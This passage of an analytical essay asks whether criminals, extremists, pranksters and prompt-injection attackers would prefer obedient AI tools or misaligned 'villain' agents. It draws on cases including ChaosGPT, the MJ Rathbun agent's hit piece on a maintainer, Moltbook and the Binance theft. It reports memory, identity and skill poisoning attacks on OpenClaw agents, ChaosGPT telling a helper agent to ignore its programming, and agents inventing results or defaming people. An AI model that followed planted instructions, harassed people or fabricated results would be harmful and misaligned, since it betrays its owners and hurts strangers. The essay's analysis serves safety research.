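The harm to the misuser depends on how much damage one bad conversation can do. A single message to the wrong person could have exposed the Iranian operation's false activist and everyone working behind him, whereas a bad message on the dating apps would usually have lost one customer. If, as a hypothetical rate, one in every 10,000 of the studio's messages had been a persona's own malicious idea, there would have been about 236 such messages in two weeks. The studio might have lost a few refills without knowing why, but any of the people who received those messages could have been badly hurt.

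A lawsuit against Google alleges that a chatbot caused this kind of harm without a misuser running it. According to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026), the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, says that Google's Gemini convinced him he was at the centre of a conspiracy and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google has said the conversations were part of a long role-play. If the family is right, a persona can endanger strangers even when nobody wants it to, and a scammer running thousands of personas would be taking that risk with other people's lives.

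An unwanted villain is therefore a minor problem for a scammer who has many victims and little fear of the police, but a serious one for a group that depends on secrecy or discipline. In both cases it adds to the danger for everyone else, because the operator's losses don't help the people the villain has already hurt. But this added danger is probably small compared with the harm obedient personas already do. The studio deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks with characters that followed orders.

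## Would someone who wants mass destruction choose a villain over a tool?

If anyone would choose a misaligned character over a compliant tool, it ought to be someone who wants to kill on a very large scale and doesn't expect to survive. Extortionists, spies and propagandists all lose something when an AI disobeys them, but this person may have nothing to lose.

### Who would press a doomsday button?

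An omnicidal agent is a person or group that wants to kill every human being. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, imagines a world where every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it on purpose. Such a person would have to want everyone else to die and place no value on their own survival. That excludes nearly all states and political terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity, as Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016).

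Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but nobody else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war that its own members would survive. Some individuals come closer. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a button that killed everyone. James Lee, who took hostages at a Discovery Channel building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, would probably have pressed one that sterilised everyone. Nobody can check these guesses, because all three are dead.

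*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates the goals of people who want mass destruction from their motives. The four possible goals are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. The goal affects the choice between a villain and a tool more than the motive does, because the goal determines what has to survive. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of revolutionaries. A machine that killed the cadre or made the planet uninhabitable would have ruined the plan.

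The last column of this table is inferred from each goal.

| Who | What has to survive | How a disobedient machine could spoil the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic groups such as Aum Shinrikyo | The believers | It might kill them too |
| RISE | Its members and a habitable Earth | It might destroy either |
| Enemies of industrial civilisation, such as the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski | People and wild nature | It might kill everyone, or build more industry |
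| Environmentalists who want human extinction | Other species | It might destroy them as well |
| People who want extinction in order to end suffering | Nobody | It might leave survivors in misery |
| People who want revenge on everyone | Nobody in particular | It might kill too few |
| People who want machines to replace humanity | The machines | It might be a poor successor |

Even people who want everybody dead can have strong views about how it happens. Negative utilitarians believe morality is about reducing suffering, and on some versions of this view, extinction would be a good way to do it. Torres expects a negative utilitarian to prefer a weapon that is very likely to kill everyone over one that would leave more people in pain. An erratic villain could easily leave survivors in pain, which is what such a person most wants to avoid. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group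 that has explicitly adopted this philosophy.

People who want machines to replace humanity are the only ones in the table who need a machine with its own aims, because a purely obedient successor would have nothing to do once nobody was left to give it orders. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether such an end would be so bad. But someone who hopes for a worthy successor would care a great deal about its aims, and would be unlikely to choose a character that behaves like a film villain. Liking the idea of machine successors is also very different from wanting to kill anyone, since the handover could be gradual and peaceful.

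People who want human extinction are dangerous only if they are willing to act on that wish and have the resources. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, wants humanity to die out but rejects violence. An obedient AI could add to the resources of someone who is already willing to act. A misaligned character might encourage someone to act who would otherwise have done nothing.

### Who needs to control a malevolent AI?

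*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people who might deliberately create a malevolent AI. Six of them, including armies, governments and criminals, want something they could get only if the AI did what they intended. Criminals, for example, would use it as a proxy to avoid risk and responsibility. Doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die "by AI", and psychopaths who want a place in the history books have a less obvious need for control. The other two kinds are people who ignore caution because they deny that AI is dangerous, and unethical safety researchers who want to justify their funding. The paper lists these people as possibilities and does not show that any of them have tried.

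*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) sets out what would have to happen before a malevolent person could cause a lasting disaster with artificial general intelligence. In several of its scenarios, someone who values death or destruction for its own sake gives an AI the same values. They might build the AI themselves, perhaps with stolen research, or take control of one that belongs to a well-meaning laboratory. They could take control as a senior employee, through a political institution or by breaking in.

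In other scenarios, the maker's values are nasty but could not cause such a disaster by themselves. The AI might end up with worse values through an error in training, or by working out what the maker's values would become after idealisation. Or the maker might only want to reverse a benevolent AI's values, rather than give it their own, so that it worked against whatever it had been built to protect. Buhler adds that this reversal would lead to catastrophe only if the original AI cared about welfare, and cared more when more lives were involved.

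The person who only wants to reverse a benevolent AI comes closest to choosing a villain, because they know what they hate but have no plan of their own. Buhler does not estimate how likely these scenarios are, so counting the scenarios of each kind doesn't show how common they would be.

### What did Aum Shinrikyo want from its weapons?

Aum Shinrikyo shows how much control one apocalyptic group wanted when it had real weapons. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election.

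For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult. The cult's biological weapons seem to have harmed no one, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. But CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that its attacks with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed 20 people and made thousands ill in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

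Asahara kept tight control. He gave the orders, and about a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members who staffed the production sites often seem not to have known what they were helping to make. The group's chosen targets included Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. According to the summary of the Danzig study reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), leaders who had turned to violence persuaded, isolated or killed dissenters. The group killed a disillusioned member for trying to leave, so it probably would not have tolerated an AI that ignored Asahara.

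Senior members of Aum Shinrikyo exaggerated the progress of their weapons projects to please Asahara, and he kept approving projects that had little chance of success. An AI that invented results, as Claude did for Chinese state hackers in 2025, would have made this problem worse, and a misaligned character that lied on purpose would have been worse still.

The cult's secrecy limited its skills, because the leaders did the key work themselves and could not freely bring in experts. A capable, obedient AI would have eased this problem by providing expertise without involving another person who might talk to the police. A villainous AI might have provided the same expertise, but it could also have exposed the group.

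Exposure would have disrupted the cult's plans. The police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions still made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. An AI that started attacking people before the cult was ready could have caused a similar setback or ended the plan.

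Some of the cult's habits would have suited a villain better than a tool. Its leaders kept going despite repeated accidents, so they evidently tolerated a lot of blowback. The cult also loved fantastical weapons, and several members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine. An AI that spoke like a prophet of the apocalypse might have fascinated them, although an obedient model could have played that part too.

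Some followers may not have cared who was in control. Shinichi Hosoi, a former member, said in an interview quoted by Cultic Studies Review (2002) that he had always thought the world was unfair and "might as well be destroyed". But people like Hosoi did not run the weapons programme. Its leaders wanted to decide who died, and they expected to live in the world afterwards.

### What did the Palm Springs bomber ask of AI?

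On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. He was suicidal and thought human life should end, so he resembles the person who might prefer a villain much more than Asahara does.

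Records from an AI chat application show that he used it to research explosives nearly four months before the attack. He wanted technical information, which a compliant tool can provide. The department's account doesn't mention a villainous persona or any request for the AI to choose a target or plan an attack by itself.

Bartkus also cared where the harm fell. He chose a place that helps people have children, so the target expressed his belief. A machine with its own aims might have picked a shopping centre, and the attack would have looked like any other bombing. He also appears to have trusted at least one other person. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park supplied him with materials, and OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two had met in online forums for people who oppose having children. Park died in custody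 on 24 June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so his case never came to trial.

The attack is weak evidence of whether Bartkus would have preferred a villain or a tool, given the choice. A chatbot in early 2025 could answer questions but could not have carried out a bombing, whatever its character. Investigators also had reason to publish the parts of his chats that supported a criminal charge, and he may have used AI in other ways.

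Later evidence suggests that attackers can still get help with planning from ordinary assistants, so those who want such help have little reason to look for a villain. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all helped federal investigators posing as members of the public to plan an attack on the power grid and a bombing meant to kill many people.

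### What about people who want chaos?

The FBI has a category for people who seem to want destruction more than any particular result. In *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), the FBI's director describes nihilistic violent extremists as people whose goals come mainly from hatred of society and who want to make it collapse by spreading "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability". Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that the number of cases was growing. By November, the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases, and cases had risen by about 85% during the year, according to IANS's *US* (2026). These figures count investigations rather than attacks or convictions.

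An indiscriminate attacker should be more willing than Bartkus to let a machine pick the victims. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* quotes researcher Marc-André Argentino describing the principle behind such violence as "destruction for its own sake". It also cites researcher Simon Purdue's warning that nihilism can wear away the instinct for self-preservation, which otherwise holds many extremists back. For such an attacker, L in the payoff formula would be close to zero, or negative if they enjoyed the unexpected damage.

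But many people in the FBI's category have more specific goals than the label suggests. Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager, was one of the first to receive it. The authorities say that he murdered his parents to get the money and freedom to start a revolution, and that he wanted to assassinate President Trump and "save the white race". Just Security welcomes the new category but warns that it could draw attention away from white supremacist violence. If the authorities are right about Casap's goals, he wanted to kill a particular man and would have had little use for an AI that preferred other victims.

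The category also covers 764, an online network whose members befriend vulnerable people, then manipulate and blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. This takes patience and control over the victim. An AI that followed its own impulses might frighten a victim away or report the abuser. A sadist may also want to cause the pain personally rather than leave it to a machine.

The FBI's figures therefore do not show that more than a thousand people would prefer a villain, though a few of them might be content with any disaster.

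### When would a villain be the better choice?

The best general argument for choosing a tool is that mass destruction is difficult. Kallenborn and Ackerman found that terrorists' ambition to end the world has vastly exceeded their ability. They think an attack that directly threatened humanity would need extraordinary skill. Individuals with this ambition are easier to imagine than groups, because a group's members must share an ideology, but a lone individual usually has less ability. An obedient AI could narrow this gap by doing some of the work that would otherwise require accomplices.

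A misaligned character could also help someone who wants mass destruction, but only while its aims matched theirs. It might prefer tormenting one person to killing a million. It might waste the operator's money, or contact the police because it enjoyed the operator's fear. The operator would mind very much being betrayed before the attack, though not after it.

An operator who has no plan could have an obedient tool make one. "Kill as many people as possible" is an order, however vague, and an agent that follows it has no aim of its own. *The desire to end the world* argues that people's urge to create self-evolving agents is especially dangerous when they also want the world to end. Its example is ChaosGPT, an early agent that was also working toward its maker's goal, which was explicitly to destroy the world.

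Operators who expect to die or go to prison need an agent that can work without them, but it doesn't have to be a villain. An obedient agent with an irrevocable standing order would keep working. Operators may also be afraid of losing their nerve. A villain might carry on even if they begged it to stop, which would help someone who wanted to make the decision irreversible. An obedient agent would do the same, though, if it had been ordered to ignore later instructions.

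The strongest argument for choosing a villain concerns AI much more capable than the people who run it. Developers want a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at all intellectual tasks, to be safe and obedient. Someone who wanted human extinction might not need it to be either. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist could ignore alignment research and build an AI without safeguards. The AI would not need to hate anyone. Torres gives the familiar example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which uses human bodies as raw material.

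If making a superintelligence obedient turned out to be much harder than making it powerful, someone who wanted mass destruction could skip the work on obedience. Every other misuser would need some control over the system to benefit from it. A destroyer might not even have to build anything. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss "existential spoilers", attacks that sabotage the measures protecting humanity from a disaster. One of their examples is removing the safeguards around a superintelligence. They think this would require more technical knowledge than most kinds of sabotage, but not skills that would be unusual in a terrorist organisation.

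This argument depends on the machine being both extremely capable and disposed to kill everyone. A misaligned superintelligence might leave humanity alone, or keep people alive in conditions that a negative utilitarian would consider worse than extinction. An obedient one would be more likely to carry out the destroyer's plan, so they would choose the misaligned one only if it was easier to obtain.

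For now, obedient systems are easier to obtain, and the misaligned characters researchers have created are mostly small, erratic models. Most people who want mass destruction therefore have more reason to choose a tool. The villain is the better choice only if the operator doesn't care who dies or what is left, the machine can succeed without human help, and no equally capable machine will obey. A person seeking revenge on everyone might meet the first condition, but the other two depend on how AI develops.

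### How much do such rare people matter?

Very few people want to destroy humanity, and fewer still would choose a villain to do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale, at least in the near to medium term. But they also think at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. These people are hard to count because, as the philosopher Simon Knutsson notes, a list of people who have expressed omnicidal urges leaves out anyone who kept quiet about them.

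Small individual risks can add up. Torres gives an example about accidents, in which 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person presses it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The same calculation applies to people who would cause extinction on purpose. If 1,000 people wanted to, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding in a given year, the combined chance would be about one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the guess about each person's chance. If that chance were one in ten billion, the average would be 800 deaths a year.

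Nobody can say which guess is closer. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a successful attack on humanity would leave nobody to study it, so there can be no direct evidence from one. Failed attempts are a poor guide, since a successful attacker might differ from everyone who failed. Still, counting misusers is a bad way to measure danger, because a hundred thousand frauds could do less harm than one attack by someone who would never appear in a survey of typical criminals.

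Wanting to cause more severe harm does not change whether someone would prefer a tool or a villain. If most people who want mass destruction choose tools, most of the expected deaths also come from tools, unless villains are much more likely to succeed. Current AI villains are probably less likely to succeed, because an attack that takes many steps gives an erratic agent many chances to fail or attract attention. A villainous superintelligence could reverse this, and then even one person willing to release it would matter more than everyone who preferred a tool.

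## What do pranksters and publicity seekers want?

Pranksters and publicity seekers want attention, and an AI that acts like a villain usually gets more of it than a well-behaved assistant. ChaosGPT's maker, for example, told it to destroy humanity, but also posted YouTube videos of it running and gave it a Twitter account. Someone who seriously meant to kill everyone would have avoided attention.

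### What did ChaosGPT do?

An anonymous programmer made ChaosGPT in April 2023 by modifying Auto-GPT, a free program that turned a language model into an agent by having it write its own next instructions. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, Auto-GPT usually developed a business idea step by step. ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents.

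ChaosGPT's maker described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) lists the motives that came with these goals, such as that humanity threatened the AI's survival and that the AI enjoyed causing chaos for its own amusement. ChaosGPT was a compliant tool playing a villain with aims of its own, since a person had chosen those aims and ordered the program to pursue them.

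The maker also switched on "continuous mode", which let the agent act without approval for each step. The video included a warning that this mode might lead the agent to "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers who liked such weapons. It then asked a helper agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to do more research. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, which didn't work, and went back to searching by itself. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* summed up the results as two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

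In a second video, a week after the first, ChaosGPT gave up on weapons because it lacked the resources and turned to manipulating people on Twitter. It planned to stay within the law and hide its true intentions, then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtag #Domination. The account had about 2,600 followers by then, according to Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*. It later had about 10,000, and Harrison Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, thought most of them were onlookers. The comments contained more mockery than praise.

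### Why didn't the failure matter?

The first video had more than 105,000 views within a week. Nobody knows who the maker is, so their motive is a guess, but they put some effort into finding an audience and didn't try to find a bomb. In the payoff formula, V was the attention and p was the chance of getting it, so the agent could fail at all five goals and still get its maker what they wanted.

The agent's failure may even have helped it get attention, because a helper agent that declares its support for peace is funny, and newspapers can laugh at a doomsday machine that only tweets. An obedient agent that ran the same searches for a user curious about nuclear weapons would have interested almost nobody.

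The show also depended on viewers being able to follow the villain's plans. ChaosGPT printed its thoughts, reasoning and plan at every step. A misaligned character that was good at deception would have hidden its plans, and viewers would have seen only a polite assistant doing nothing remarkable. A publicity seeker therefore has little use for this kind of character, even though it is the most dangerous.

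### Who made Tay a villain?

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 for people aged 18 to 24. Users taught it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust, in what Microsoft called a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". BBC's *Tay* reports that the company shut the chatbot down within 24 hours and apologised.

Microsoft wrote the original character, and the users who changed it apparently wanted to see a large company's chatbot behave disgracefully. They intended the offence but risked almost nothing because Microsoft faced the backlash, much like attackers who plant instructions in other people's agents.

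Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert, built an offensive bot in 2022. He trained it on 134.5 million posts from a 4chan board known for racism and conspiracy theories, released it there and presented it on YouTube as the worst AI ever. Fortune (2022) reports that nine further bots made 15,000 posts, and many readers took the bots for people. Kilcher's villain had to pass as a regular on the board, a skill ChaosGPT lacked. He deliberately chose training material that would make it offensive, but he seems to have wanted to show what such a model would do more than to hurt anyone in particular.

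### Did anyone order the attack on Scott Shambaugh?

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

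The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a statement in which the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their usual messages to the agent were five to ten words long. After people complained, they told it to act more professionally. They also left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology from the operator, beginning with "if".

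It isn't clear who wrote the character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent's personality in a text file the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but the file's only real rule was not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own character.

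Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. The post appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written it by hand, and it contained obvious invented facts. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll had created it. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time, and Shambaugh had no logs of its activity outside GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code.

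He argues that the answer makes little difference to the people such agents attack. The post was effective whoever was behind it, since about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. But the answer does matter for understanding what the operator wanted. An operator who ordered the attack was using the agent as a compliant tool for harassment, while one who didn't order it got an unwanted villain through carelessness. In neither case did the operator ask for a character that would choose its own victims.

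The operator may still have come to enjoy having a villain. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the viral reaction to switch the agent off. A person can therefore become a publicity seeker after the harm has begun, and leave a villainous agent running even though they would never have asked for one.

### Who wrote Moltbook's villains?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. According to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*, an agent named Evil soon published "Total Purge", a manifesto that called humans a failure. Many people took such posts as a sign that AI was turning against its makers.

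Some of the alarming material was advertising or forgery. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes another popular fake, which appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. Someone who only wants a shocking screenshot may not need an AI.

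There were also far fewer people than agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people running 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents were acting by themselves. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so one left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who keeps telling an agent to post will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

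coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

The first anti-human post came from an agent that scored 0.88, in the ambiguous middle range. Li has stronger evidence from a security breach that forced the site offline for 44 hours, after which every agent had to log in again. The share of posts with anti-human content then fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, the largest drop of any viral theme. Li concludes that people had been keeping the theme going.

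That conclusion is plausible but far from certain. Interest in the manifestos might have faded anyway, and Li gives conflicting accounts of whether human-influenced or scheduled agents returned first after the restart. Timing also can't show who wrote a character. If somebody named an agent Evil, gave it a hateful personality and left it to post every four hours, it would look fully autonomous.

A manifesto might not need even that much human help. Tech Brew (2026) argues that any version of Moltbook would probably have produced one, because models learn from so many stories about robots taking over the world. Whoever wrote the posts, human or not, seems to have wanted attention more than a purge of humans. One group of 118 identical posts combined the slogan "No more humans" with an offer to trade upvotes.

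### What sets this group apart?

Pranksters and publicity seekers want an agent whose actions get noticed, unlike spies, who want one that leaves no trace. They also need less competence from it than other misusers do, and can treat surprises as part of the show. When ChaosGPT abandoned its plan and started tweeting threats, which would have horrified an extortionist, its maker turned the behaviour into a second video.

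This makes publicity seekers the most likely to want a villain, but they usually want only the appearance of one. ChaosGPT was following its user's instructions, and some of Moltbook's most famous posts were fakes or adverts. A misaligned character could be more surprising, but it might also become boring, or embarrass its owner instead of entertaining the audience.

Most people who enjoy making chatbots misbehave aren't misusers. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people who test the limits of language models. Their motives included curiosity, fun, concern about the technology, work and the company of others doing the same. The study defines the activity as non-malicious, so it can't show how many pranksters mean harm. A person can satisfy all of these motives in a private chat, and the risk to others begins when someone makes the result public.

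### Should people build villains as a warning?

Some researchers and campaigners create or publicise harmful agents to warn people of a danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used ChaosGPT this way. It acknowledged that the agent could do little more than tweet, but pointed out that once AI can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask for it. It called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the outcome depends on the least cautious of them.

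The case for building such agents is that most people underestimate what current models can do, and a working example persuades them better than an argument. It may also push a company to improve its safeguards before a more capable model comes out. If researchers can turn an ordinary model into a harmful agent in an afternoon, defenders need to know that before criminals find out.

But a demonstration can mislead people. ChaosGPT showed that a model would accept a villain's role, which is no evidence that models become villains on their own. Its clumsiness also reassured Vice, which concluded that people had little to fear from the easily available tools of the time. That was reasonable in 2023 but would be a poor guide to the agents of 2026. A public demonstration can also give imitators a method, and it may involve strangers who never agreed to take part, as Kilcher's did.

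These objections apply mainly to public stunts. A team can give much the same warning at less risk by testing a harmful agent in an isolated system, telling the developer how they did it and publishing only the results. This will get less attention, which is a real drawback for a campaigner, but accepting that is a good sign that the team wants to warn people rather than seek publicity.

### When does a stunt become dangerous?

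ChaosGPT's maker could leave it in continuous mode because it had almost no means of hurting anyone. Agents in 2026 can have their own email accounts and money to spend, and can work unattended for weeks. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that such agents sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks. Most offered articles or odd services for money. One agent, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that every action drained its budget and that finding work was a matter of survival.

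That agent had received no orders in 26 days, so it was not a skilled manipulator. But its emails reached people whether or not they followed it on Twitter, and they pressured strangers even though the agent had no villainous goal. If it had ChaosGPT's five goals, it could use the same inbox and budget for threats or fraud. A more capable agent could do much worse. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people.

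A more capable agent can also make unscripted surprises too risky for the prankster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surprises add 10 to the value of a show. If the agent can only tweet, the surprises do the prankster no harm. If they carry a 1% chance of a 2,000 loss from damages or prison time, the expected loss is 20, which is more than they add. A sensible publicity seeker would then use a villain that follows a script, though a careless one might copy the 2023 stunt without noticing that the risk had changed.

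Giving a prompt to an agent with money and accounts, then leaving the agent to run unattended for days, is different from giving the same prompt to a chatbot. Even if the person intends a joke, they have ordered a machine to hurt people and given it the means to try.

A fair test would give ChaosGPT's description and goals to a 2023 agent and a 2026 agent in the same sealed environment, with simulated people, accounts and money. Researchers would run each agent many times and count completed harmful actions, since ChaosGPT only ever produced threatening words. They would also need to test agents with the same goals but no villainous character, to see whether the character made a difference. The newer agent might refuse, as ChaosGPT's helper did in 2023, so the test should include models with their refusals removed.

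None of the public cases comes close to this. ChaosGPT's videos show only what its maker chose to post, Moltbook mixed agents with people, and no outsider has checked the messages that MJ Rathbun's operator sent.

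## What do attackers want from a character placed in someone else's agent?

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to read its email and pay its bills. An attacker who gets the agent to follow planted instructions doesn't run it, pay for it or answer for what it does. If the agent sends money to the wrong account or insults a customer, the company suffers. In the payoff formula, much of L moves from the misuser to the victim, so the attacker seems to lose one of the main reasons to avoid a misaligned character.

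A drawback of planting instructions in someone else's agent is that the attacker may get only one chance to say what they want. An extortionist who asks an AI for a ransom letter can ask for another if they dislike the first. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies attackers who trick an assistant into storing a false memory about its user. It assumes that the attacker can't read the assistant's memory and takes no part in the later conversations where the false memory has its effect. Such an attacker can't correct a mistake or call the agent off.

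What an attacker wants from the agent depends on the crime. A thief wants the company's agent to take the thief's orders without anyone noticing. A saboteur wants it to fail, destroy something or disgrace the company, and might be content with an erratic, villainous character that did any of these.

An agent that does harm on a stranger's specific orders is obeying the wrong person, not acting as a misaligned character, although the company may find it hard to tell the difference.

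### Why would a thief want a loyal agent?

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker gains by altering the information an agent keeps between conversations. They connected OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, to an email account, a payment service in test mode and a computer's files. They ran it with four models and tried to cause twelve kinds of harm. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

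| What the researchers altered | Average success rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | 10.0% and 36.7% |
| Stored facts | 74.4% | 44.2% and 89.2% |
| Identity settings, such as trusted contacts | 64.3% | 33.1% and 85.4% |
| Skills | 68.3% | 55.4% and 88.5% |

In the examples the researchers describe in detail, the agent never turned against its owner. A false fact made a batch of refunds look routine. A false contact made a destination appear to belong to the owner, so sending login credentials there seemed safe, even though the agent still treated them as sensitive. A tampered skill deleted the agent's files while the agent was doing an ordinary job.

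Seven of the twelve harms, such as copying a passport scan or customer records, would mainly suit a thief. The other five, such as deleting emails or cancelling customers' subscriptions, would suit a saboteur. None of the twelve needed a hostile character. The researchers owned the agent they attacked, so their results show what tampering can achieve but provide little evidence of how often an outsider could manage it.

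A loyal agent is useful to a thief because its owner keeps trusting it. Suppose the small company's agent secretly forwards one valuable document a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices. The thief can expect about 100 days of documents (1 ÷ 0.01). If the agent also had a villainous character that insulted customers and made up invoices, the daily chance of discovery might be 20%, and the thief could expect only five days. These numbers are invented, but they show why the thief still has an L to worry about. The insults harm the company, but they also make the thief lose access sooner.

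Pulipaka and colleagues give a milder example, in which a false memory tells the assistant that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. The seller profits only while the assistant seems to be giving honest advice. If the assistant also gave malicious advice, the user would probably stop following its drink recommendations.

### What did the Binance thieves need from an AI tool?

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), which denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

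The thieves had spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly through the fake job interview. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an AI tool belonging to Binance to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the company's wallets. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. He thinks the attack was new because the AI belonged to the victim, since no other step required a model. He also calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

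Nine days passed between the use of the tool and the theft, and Binance was capable of noticing trouble in that time. *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in June, an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program instead, and the company detected the problem and replaced his computer. If the hijacked tool had deleted files or abused its users in October, someone might have investigated before the thieves were ready.

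Being noticed still cost the thieves money after the theft. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes and then moved on to others. By 3 November, freezes and interceptions had cost them about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what they took.

The thieves may have given the tool orders from the computer they controlled, which would not be indirect prompt injection. Either way, they needed it to do a particular job without attracting attention. State hackers who run their own AI agents want the same.

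### What do planted instructions ask for?

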